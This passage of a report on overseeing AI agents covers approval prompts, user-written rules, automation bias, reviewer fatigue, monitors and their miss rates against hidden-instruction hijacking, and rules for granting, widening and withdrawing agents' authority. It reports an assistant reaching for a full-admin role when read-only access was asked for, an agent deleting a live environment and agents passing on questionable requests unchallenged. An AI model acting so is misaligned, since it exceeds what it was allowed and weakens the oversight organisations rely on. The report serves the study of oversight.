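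People can also approve a whole plan before the agent starts. *Waypoint* (2026) presents a tool for this and describes an earlier one, HULA, whose users approved 82 percent of the plans it generated. As with permission prompts, the approval rate doesn't show how carefully users read the plans. Waypoint keeps the plan next to evidence of what the agent did, so developers can compare the two instead of trusting the plan.

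### Rules that users write themselves

Standing rules could avoid the problem of tired reviewers, because people write them before the agent starts work. Yan (2026) tested this in August 2026 in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a preregistered study with the main measures and exclusions fixed beforehand. The analysis covered 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

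Some participants approved or refused each action themselves. Others had an automated reviewer, which let eight actions through and asked the participant about the remaining ten. A third group wrote rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each kind of action, they chose whether the assistant could always act, had to ask first or could never act.

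| | Approve each action | Automated reviewer | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Overreach blocked in total | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than approving each action. Yan had randomly assigned the initial participants to the three designs, then later recruited more people only for the rules. The initial sample therefore gives a fairer comparison. The gap there was 25 points, but only 16 people in that sample wrote rules, so the true gap could plausibly be between 10 and 40 points. The difference between the rules and the automated reviewer was less certain.

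The rules had so little effect partly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which left the decisions to be made during the day. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead when the assistant asked. All the actions involving private information were overreach, so "never" would have blocked only overreach there, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They couldn't have known this when they set the rules, and deferring the decision must have seemed sensible.

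This explains why the rules were no better than approving each action, but not why they were worse. The approval rate was high partly because people who chose "never" for some kind of action weren't asked about it. But that can't explain most of the gap. Of all 245 overreach actions in the rules group, including those that no prompt covered, 60 percent went ahead, compared with 40 percent among people who approved each action. People who had written rules must have been more willing to say yes. Yan's study can't show why, but they may have felt that writing rules was precaution enough, or overreach may have been easier to notice for people who were also judging every routine calendar entry.

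Some of these approvals were proper. The participant was in charge of the simulated day, so agreeing to $12 of travel insurance authorized the purchase, even though nobody had asked for the insurance. All 31 people in the rules group whom the assistant asked about calling the airport to confirm a flight said yes, which seems harmless. It is more worrying that participants approved 24 of the assistant's 56 requests to do something they had said, before the day began, it should never do. Participants still reported feeling highly in control under all three designs, so a company can't judge its permission system by asking staff whether they feel in control.

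The automated reviewer identified all seven overreach actions and asked about each one, but participants approved 46 percent of them. A reviewer can therefore detect every overreach and still prevent only about half of them if the person it warns tends to approve requests.

### Making people answer for accuracy

Psychologists were testing remedies for automation bias long before AI agents existed. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported that students made fewer automation bias errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance. But Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that making airline pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance in simulated flights. An after-the-fact analysis found that pilots who already felt accountable did better. Pilots answer for their flights every day, so the experimenters'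 instructions may have added little.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a later test in which 52 students identified friends and enemies in simulated combat, using an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, unless they were held accountable. In a thesis on the subject, Wilkins still found surprisingly little research on accountability in work with automation.

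On this evidence, accountability is worth trying with staff who feel that an agent's mistakes aren't theirs, like some of the managers who reviewed ALEX-3's drafts. It also matters what staff are accountable for. Clerks have a reason to check the invoices if they are accountable for wrong payments, but a reason to approve them quickly if they are accountable for the number processed.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

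Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to make people think before they accepted an AI's suggestion. In an online study, they showed 199 adults pictures of meals and asked which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave the right answer for 75 percent of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to either make their own decision first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it. The researchers found no significant differences among these three designs and analyzed them together.

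| | Suggestion shown at once | Decide first, wait or click | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The slower designs more than tripled the share of right answers on meals where the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those meals. Over all the meals, the slower designs made no significant difference, because people who stopped to think rejected more of the AI's good suggestions as well as more of its bad ones. The AI was right on three-quarters of the meals, and a rough calculation from the totals implies that accuracy on those fell from about 72 to 67 percent.

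This trade-off becomes less favorable as the AI improves. If the same rates held for an AI that was wrong once in 100 cases, slowing people down would stop them from accepting about 0.2 wrong answers per 100 but make them reject about 5 right ones. It would then be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did at least 26 times as much damage as rejecting a right one. Deleting a customer database easily meets that threshold, unlike mislabeling a support ticket. The rates come from a trial that used pictures of food, so the exact threshold means little, but a company should probably slow people down only for a few serious decisions.

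Deciding first also takes effort that people don't always want to make. Participants rated the slower designs as more complex. When the AI was wrong, only participants who enjoy effortful thinking improved significantly on a stricter measure that also required choosing the best replacement ingredient.

### Does overseeing an agent wear people out?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer," meaning that even a capable reviewer gets worse at the job by doing it. They apply Bainbridge's ironies of automation to agents and say that a reviewer who rarely has to step in loses attention and skill. They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well and may train on it. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds fluent and confident, training will produce more fluent and confident output, which is harder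 to review.

This is a position paper, and Mitchell and colleagues ran no trial of their own. The decline among Anthropic's testers is consistent with the argument about attention, but it happened within a single session and might have disappeared after a night's sleep. Evidence of lasting harm comes mostly from other kinds of automation. One study the paper cites, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), followed doctors in Poland who began using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the share of patients in whom these doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 percent before its introduction to 22.4 percent afterward. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

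Mitchell and colleagues propose a long list of supports, and the evidence for them varies. An experiment supports rotation, which moves people between tasks or between working with and without AI. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy found in 1996 that people who took over an automated task for ten minutes were better at noticing the automation's failures afterward. Mitchell and colleagues also cite work by Cummings and colleagues (2013) on boredom among people supervising several unmanned vehicles, but it is stronger evidence that the problem exists than that the remedy works.

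Regular practice without AI is meant to prevent the kind of decline seen among the Polish doctors. Their study gives a reason to try this but didn't test whether it works. If the clerk who handles the invoice agent's five strangest cases also matched 20 ordinary invoices by hand each week, the company could at least find out whether the clerk still knew how to match them.

Separation of roles means that whoever approves an agent's output shouldn't benefit from its approval. Mitchell and colleagues take this principle from Sterz and colleagues, whose argument for it is persuasive but based on incentives, not a trial. The developer who shipped unread code to meet a three-hour deadline was both the agent's user and its overseer, and a reviewer without that deadline would have had less reason to hurry. But a separate reviewer also needs a separate task. In Skitka's flight simulator, adding a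 second crew member who watched the same screen didn't reduce errors.

Breaks and planted errors have more practical support. Helton and Russell (2015) found that rest restored people's vigilance better than other interruptions. Airport security services already insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of luggage to see whether screeners notice. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that when a reviewer misses a planted error, it could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that measuring reviewers this way is workplace surveillance, which an employer could later use against them, and that reviewers may learn to satisfy the measure instead of doing the job.

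Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that better tools will solve the problem, but they point out that no display can cure the fatigue of a long session. In the trial by Hossain and colleagues, better prompts cut bad approvals by more than half, but each volunteer made only 12 decisions, too few to show whether the prompts still help after hundreds of decisions.

### Letting software do the checking

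If people refuse one dangerous command in seven and software blocks eight in nine, the case for replacing most prompts with software is hard to dispute, at least for routine commands. Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend automated checks for anything that doesn't require judgment, so that people can save their attention for the rest. Hossain and colleagues, who don't sell a coding agent, got similar results with a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from. It detected 89 percent of 120 violations. When it also blocked the actions it flagged, the share of single-agent runs that ended in a harmful effect fell from 43 to 5 percent.

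Some of Anthropic's other evidence shows little about how much auto mode helps. In an outside evaluation, none of 720 attempts to hijack Anthropic's newest models through hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. But such attempts succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time even without permission checks, which left auto mode almost nothing to improve. In harder tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, auto mode at first missed 12 percent of simulated attacks, and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it.

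The software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step, but notes that 11 percent of the dangerous commands still got past it. He wants more independent confirmation and would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, because that approach doesn't depend on a person or machine recognizing a bad command. However, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes, which isolate an agent from the rest of a system, as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new thing the agent needs.

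Even a check that caught every dangerous command would not determine whether the agent should be doing the job. Auto mode looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, and for actions that don't match the user's request. It can enforce a limit that somebody has set. For example, when an Anthropic employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, and auto mode stopped it.

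Such a check would pass every step taken by the agent that shortlists job applicants, because a manager asked for the shortlist and sorting files destroys nothing. Yet the agent would be making most of the decisions. For the agent that kept correcting addresses after the migration, a check might detect that nobody had asked for the corrections, but only if it had a record that the migration was over. Whoever runs the customer database should decide whether correcting addresses is the agent's job.

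The same question applies to the check itself, because it determines which actions a person sees. On Anthropic's Team plan, new sessions began using auto mode on August 14, 2026, unless a user or administrator had already chosen another setting. Users got a notice, administrators could turn it off, and larger customers on the Enterprise plan had to opt in at first. But a small company that left its settings alone handed most of its approvals to software on a date Anthropic chose, possibly without anyone at the company deciding to do so.

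Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its own trial suggests that they would review such a change badly if they had already handled fifty other prompts that day. To review well, they would need someone to choose the few changes that matter and to make sure they have enough time and information to refuse a change.

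## Rules for granting, widening and withdrawing an agent's authority

A company can check each thing an agent does and still lose track of who is deciding. Suppose an accounts department authorizes an agent to recommend which invoices to pay and leaves the decision to a clerk. The agent makes 400 recommendations a week. At first the clerk opens every invoice, spending about two minutes on each, or 13 hours a week. By the fourth month the clerk has taken on other work, the recommendations have nearly always looked right, and the clerk signs each day's batch without reading it.

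The agent still only drafts recommendations, but in practice it now decides which invoices the company pays, and nobody gave it that authority. To prevent this, a company needs rules for the agent's mandate as a whole, including who can widen it and how to withdraw it.

### A written mandate with an owner

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook produced with the consulting firm Capgemini, observes that organizations can increasingly describe what an agent is able to do but often can't determine what it has permission to do in a particular workflow. To address this, it proposes a record with seven sections called the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. A company fills one in for each job it gives an agent, so an agent with two jobs needs two profiles. The invoice agent's profile might look like this.

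| Section | Entry for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | Recommends whether to pay supplier invoices; never changes supplier details |
| B. Operating context | Accounts department; invoices, purchase orders and supplier records |
| C. Authority and consequential events | May read records and draft recommendations; a clerk must approve each payment |
| D. Controls and enforcement | A login that can read records but can't reach the payment system |
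| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | Results on old invoices with known answers; the results it would need before doing more |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | Each recommendation, the clerk's response, and any change of model |
| G. Sign-offs and re-authorization | Who approved this profile, and the date of the next review |

A written mandate helps most against overly broad access, because it gives engineers a limit to build into the agent's permissions. The main drawback is the time it takes to write and maintain. The World Economic Forum lets companies match the level of detail to the risk, and an agent that an employee builds for personal use needs no profile until it accesses company systems, works across teams or does something with serious consequences.

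The profile helps much less with deference. If the clerk keeps approving payments but stops reading the invoices, every entry in the table is still true, including the one that says the clerk approves each payment. To catch this, the company would have to write down what an approval involves, such as opening the invoice, and check whether clerks do it.

A mandate can also permit bad decisions. In *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority*, Duet, who works at the Forum, describes Mona, an agent that the startup Andon Labs put in charge of a small café in Stockholm. Mona ordered large quantities of supplies that didn't match the café's menu. Duet attributes this partly to unclear boundaries, but any sensible mandate would let a café manager order supplies. A spending cap, which the playbook also suggests, would at least have limited the waste.

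The Forum developed the profile through working groups, workshops and interviews, and does not report a trial of it. The closest evidence is Yan's experiment, in which rules that users wrote themselves did worse than approving each action. However, those rules were personal preferences, not a company's mandate.

The playbook also requires a named deployment owner, who is accountable for the agent's results, and a risk owner, who approves the original mandate and any expansion. IMDA's framework for Singapore, now in version 1.5, is less strict and would let a company tie an agent's identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent. Naming a department is worse than naming a person, because everyone in the department can assume that a colleague is watching the agent. The framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*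 points out that organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

A named owner mainly guards against permissions that nobody remembers granting. The owner also needs information about the reviewers to notice when they start deferring to the agent. IMDA suggests tracking how often people override an agent and how long they take to respond. If the head of accounts owns the invoice agent and sees that the clerk's typical response time has dropped from two minutes to three seconds, the clerk is almost certainly deferring to the agent instead of checking its work.

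The experiments on accountability described earlier had mixed results. Ownership can also be unfair, since an owner with 30 agents and no time to look at them is mostly there to take the blame.

### Logins, advice and expiry dates

The invoice agent should have its own login, so it can't approve payments in the clerk's name. IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique identity and recording whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular person.

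Giving an agent its own login can undermine a two-person rule. If payments above $10,000 need two approvals and the payment system only counts accounts, a clerk and the agent can meet the requirement. The system should ignore the agent's approval and count whoever is directing the agent only once. A correctly configured two-person rule would have stopped Kiro from deleting a live environment with only one engineer involved. It wouldn't stop two clerks from approving the agent's recommendation without reading it.

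IMDA acknowledges that current systems for verifying identity usually assume a single individual, and have trouble with an agent that works for several people with different permissions or starts agents of its own. Under the World Economic Forum's rule for agents that call other agents, the second agent may do only what both have permission to do. Suppose the invoice agent can read invoices and supplier records, and it calls an agent that can read invoices and send email. During that job, the second agent can only read invoices. This prevents the invoice agent from using the second agent to send email.

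Access limits are easy to test. The property company City Developments Limited had a consultancy, Knovel Engineering, try to get around the limits in its internal system. The testers logged in as users with restricted access and asked increasingly indirect questions about data those users had no right to see. For instance, a user with access only to property data might ask about a hotel's revenue. The testers then compared the answers with those given to authorized users.

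Another design lets an agent advise but not act. At Bank of Singapore, agents draft memos on where a customer's wealth came from, and human reviewers make the decisions. Dayos, a company that sells business automation, divides its own IT requests into three tiers according to how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. For about 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, the agent acts without an engineer. For another 30 percent, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. It doesn't touch the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes. Both accounts come from IMDA's case studies, which describe what companies do but seldom compare it with alternatives.

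An agent that can only advise cannot pay a bill by itself, but a person has to spend time on every decision. The invoice agent has only the right to advise, and it gained authority anyway. The managers who missed errors in ALEX-3's drafts and the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions were also using systems that could only advise. A company that relies on this design has to protect the time people need to disagree.

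IMDA suggests that a company could require a person to give a written reason for either approving or rejecting a high-risk action, so that approving is no longer easier than rejecting. But the clerk who handles 400 routine invoices a week would soon paste in the same reason each time.

Setting permissions to expire helps keep them from outlasting their purpose. Write access granted for a weekend migration, for example, would end on Monday even if nobody remembered to withdraw it. IMDA recommends permissions that last for a set time or a single session and that an agent can't pass on. At Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, the human resources director issues the payroll agent a new digital credential before each monthly run. The credential specifies which employees' records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the most money the agent may transfer in total. Secure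 hardware blocks any action outside those terms.

Some permissions in IMDA's examples don't expire. In CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding agent, approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval to run a shell command is permanent for that project or command. Permanent approval saves the user from constant prompts, but CodeBuddy can require approval again if a later command looks suspicious.

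Permissions that expire have to be renewed, and a company with 40 agents on monthly permissions would have 480 renewals a year. A busy manager could sign those unread too. It would make more sense to renew the riskiest permissions monthly and the rest once or twice a year. The renewal form could also help show whether the clerk is deferring to the agent, if it included a description of the last recommendation the clerk had rejected.

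### Widening the mandate and taking it back

After six months, the head of accounts openly proposes letting the agent pay invoices under $500 by itself. Under the World Economic Forum's playbook, the agent would have to pass a "promotion gate", which requires it to meet standards the company set beforehand and the risk owner to sign a revised profile. New tools, a new setting, an incident or a change in the agent's behavior can also trigger a review.

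IMDA similarly recommends more thorough reviews for bigger changes. Rewording an agent's instructions might need only a quick review, while switching to a new model or giving the agent more autonomy may require a full one.

If a company reviews each expansion of an agent's authority first, the agent can't gain new tasks just because it did well at old ones. The review also delays useful work, especially if the company waits for more evidence than a short record provides. A gradual rollout can reduce the delay. Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, first gave coding agents to its own employees, for low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools, while it prepared controls for wider use. This helped it fix technical problems before other agencies joined, but without a comparison group, GovTech couldn't tell whether the gradual approach prevented any harm.

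None of these reviews will work if the company is wrong about how carefully people check the agent. The playbook recommends regular exercises using cases with known answers. In the accounts department, a manager could add ten wrong recommendations a month to the clerk's queue, perhaps duplicate invoices, and block the payments in case the clerk approves them. The clerk who signed without reading would miss all ten. The drawbacks are the work of making the errors realistic and the resentment of staff who feel their employer is trying to trick them.

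A company must also be able to take work back from an agent. The World Economic Forum requires companies to test, before an agent goes live, that they can pause it, revoke its access and reverse its changes. When they retire an agent, they must remove its credentials and hand its tasks to a person or another system.

A company that tests whether it can turn an agent off should also check that its staff can do the agent's work. Suppose the accounts department turns the agent off for one day each quarter. The clerk now has 80 invoices to check, which should take under three hours, but has only one hour free and no longer remembers how to handle foreign suppliers. The company has the right to withdraw the agent's authority but can't do so in practice. It is better to discover this during a planned test than during an outage. IMDA also warns that staff can lose skills in this way. Practice days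 would probably help, but the evidence that skills are lost is stronger than the evidence that practice days help.

### Agents that don't object

So far, the agent has had too much influence over the clerk, but it can also obey a request it ought to question. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) borrows the idea of an "authority gradient" from aviation. When one person has much more rank or experience than another, the junior one may not speak up about a mistake. The senior one may also overestimate what the junior one knows and give instructions that are too vague.

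Tomašev and colleagues apply this to AI agents, which may be reluctant to challenge a request because their training makes them eager to please and to follow instructions. If the head of purchasing tells the invoice agent to recommend an invoice that has no purchase order, the agent may do it, and the clerk then signs a recommendation that neither of them has questioned.

Tomašev and colleagues apply Barnard's zone of indifference, the range of orders a person follows without questioning them, to AI agents. For an agent, the zone contains every request that doesn't trigger a safety filter or break its instructions. In a chain of agents, each can pass on a slightly wrong request without any of them questioning it. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognize when a request is technically allowed but ambiguous enough to challenge or refer to a person. This would interrupt people more often,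 and people who are interrupted too often tend to stop reading the messages.

Tomašev and colleagues also recommend steeper authority gradients, presumably meaning tighter control from above, for irreversible tasks such as deleting a database. But by their own account a steep gradient discourages objections, and objections are most valuable when a task can't be undone. A company could avoid this problem by not letting the agent carry out such a task alone and by clearly requiring it to report any doubts about the task.

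A clerk who regards the agent as the expert may also hesitate to contradict it, much as a junior pilot hesitates to contradict a captain. The agent has no rank, but expectation-states theory suggests that apparent competence can have a similar effect.

Their framework relies less on fixed rules than the Forum's profile does. They draw on contingency theory, which holds that no organizational structure is best everywhere, to argue that the amount of oversight should change with the task. They also accept that for short, predictable and unimportant tasks, careful delegation can take more effort than the work is worth.

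### Letting authority follow performance

One could go further and adjust an agent's authority continuously as evidence about its performance comes in. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes a policy for doing this. It gives the AI's recommendation a weight, α, between 0 and 1, and gives the rest of the weight to an existing method that the organization has tested independently:

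action taken = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × existing method's recommendation

Dixon's examples concern investments, but the same steps could set the accounts department's daily limit on payments. Suppose the existing method recommends a limit of $60,000 and the AI recommends $100,000. The right limit depends on whether criminals are sending a wave of fake invoices, which nobody can observe directly. Yesterday the company put the chance of a fraud wave at 20 percent.

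1. The AI examines today's information. It returns a recommendation, a statement of its confidence and a probability for each condition, here 60 percent for a fraud wave.
2. The company updates yesterday's belief for the passage of time. If a fraud wave starts on 10 percent of normal days and continues on 80 percent of fraud days, the chance of one today is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 24 percent.
3. Bayes' rule combines this with the AI's evidence: (0.6 × 0.24) / (0.6 × 0.24 + 0.4 × 0.76), or about 32 percent.
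4. The company calculates "Belief-at-Risk", which is uncertainty × (1 + change in belief) × expected loss. If wrong payments cost $1,000 on a normal day and $10,000 on a fraud day, this is 0.91 × 1.04 × $3,893, or about $3,670. It would have been about $2,020 if the belief had stayed at 20 percent.
5. The policy estimates the value of each allowed level of α. It starts from the expected return and subtracts penalties for ordinary risk, for departing from the existing method, for the cost of intervening, and for α × Belief-at-Risk. It then adds the expected value of later decisions and picks the best level.
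6. The company acts on the weighted average. If α falls from 0.75 to 0.25, the payment limit falls from $90,000 to $70,000.
7. It saves the result and today's belief for tomorrow.

If the AI claims to be more confident and nothing else changes, α stays the same. People in the experiments described earlier, by contrast, tended to follow advisors who merely sounded certain. Managers set the size of the penalties, so a cautious company can give the AI less weight without changing the AI itself.

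The policy depends on demanding assumptions. The organization needs a sound existing method, a list of the possible hidden conditions, and reasonable estimates of how often they change and how much loss each would cause. It also has to learn how decisions turned out. And a weighted average makes sense for a payment limit or an investment, but not for a yes-or-no decision such as whether to hire someone.

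Dixon tested the policy in simulated markets, with 500 runs for each of four kinds of AI. The table shows average annual growth.

| Simulated AI | Existing method alone | AI alone | Dixon's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fragile, then failing | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| "Perfect" | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

The policy protected the investor well when the AI failed. It captured only a third of the extra growth available from the "perfect" AI, and with the bad AI it did somewhat worse than ignoring the AI would have.

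Dixon also compared this policy with five simpler ones that had the same information, including a fixed weight and a rule that relied on the AI's past reliability. Dixon's policy got the best governance score for three of the four kinds of AI. For the fourth, a persistently poor AI, a simple rule that pulled decisions toward the existing method did slightly better. The governance score penalizes giving the AI weight at risky times, and Dixon's policy was built to optimize something similar, which gave it an advantage. On risk-adjusted returns, Dixon's policy had the same average rank as a rule that followed the AI's stated confidence.

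The policy had more mixed results in a replay of historical market data. As Dixon improved the quality of the AI's evidence, the policy raised the AI's weight from 0.26 to 0.76, as intended, but the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return for the risk taken, fell from 1.54 to −0.08. Dixon counts this test as support because authority followed the quality of the evidence, though an investor would probably care more about the return. Dixon has not yet tried the policy on an AI system running continuously.

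### Who measures the performance?

The best argument for this approach is that fixed rules waste the work of a good agent. If the invoice agent becomes more accurate than the clerk, making the clerk decide every case again adds delay and perhaps errors. People also work around rules they find pointless, as many users did when they switched off their coding agent's permission prompts. A policy based on performance can respond within days when an agent improves or deteriorates, whereas the Forum's profile might go months without a review if nobody notices a reason to hold one before the scheduled date.

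The people measuring the agent's performance may already defer to it, which can make it look more accurate than it is. Suppose 5 percent of the invoice agent's recommendations are wrong, and the company counts a recommendation as right unless the clerk rejects it. If the clerk reads every recommendation and catches every mistake, the agent's recorded accuracy is 95 percent. If the clerk reads only one in ten, it is 99.5 percent. If the company then gives the agent more authority and the clerk reads only one in 50, recorded accuracy rises to 99.9 percent, even though 5 percent of the recommendations are still wrong.

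IMDA treats a low override rate as a possible sign of rubber-stamping, though a careless performance-based policy would count it as a reason to give the agent more authority.

Dixon's investments mostly avoid this problem because market prices show how a decision turned out, whoever made it. Many office decisions have no such measure. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, point out that legal work, unlike software, needs a qualified person to assess it. They also distinguish capability from reliability, which is succeeding consistently over repeated trials. Invoices fall between investments and legal work because a supplier will complain about a missing payment but may keep quiet about being paid twice.

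The independent method, which for the accounts department is a clerk matching invoices by hand, can also get worse. After a year of signing without reading, the clerk may be slow and out of practice, which makes the agent look better by comparison.

A sensible compromise would be to narrow an agent's authority automatically after poor results but require a person to approve any expansion. The World Economic Forum's playbook takes a similar approach, calling for immediate containment when an agent shows warning signs such as accumulating credentials, and for new evidence and signatures before expansion. Mistakenly expanding authority could do much more harm than mistakenly restricting it, which would usually delay work, and the mistake could be harder to notice.

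Evidence for widening an agent's authority should come from someone who hasn't seen its recommendations. The accounts department could have an experienced bookkeeper decide a random sample of 300 invoices under $500 from regular suppliers, which would take about ten hours. If the agent's recommendations matched the bookkeeper's decisions on all 300, and the bookkeeper was right, the company could be fairly confident that the agent gets no more than about 1 percent of such invoices wrong. It could then authorize the agent in writing to approve these invoices, with an owner, an expiry date and a cap on the weekly total. If they made up 340 of the 400 invoices each week, the clerk would have 60 left to decide and could read them in two hours.
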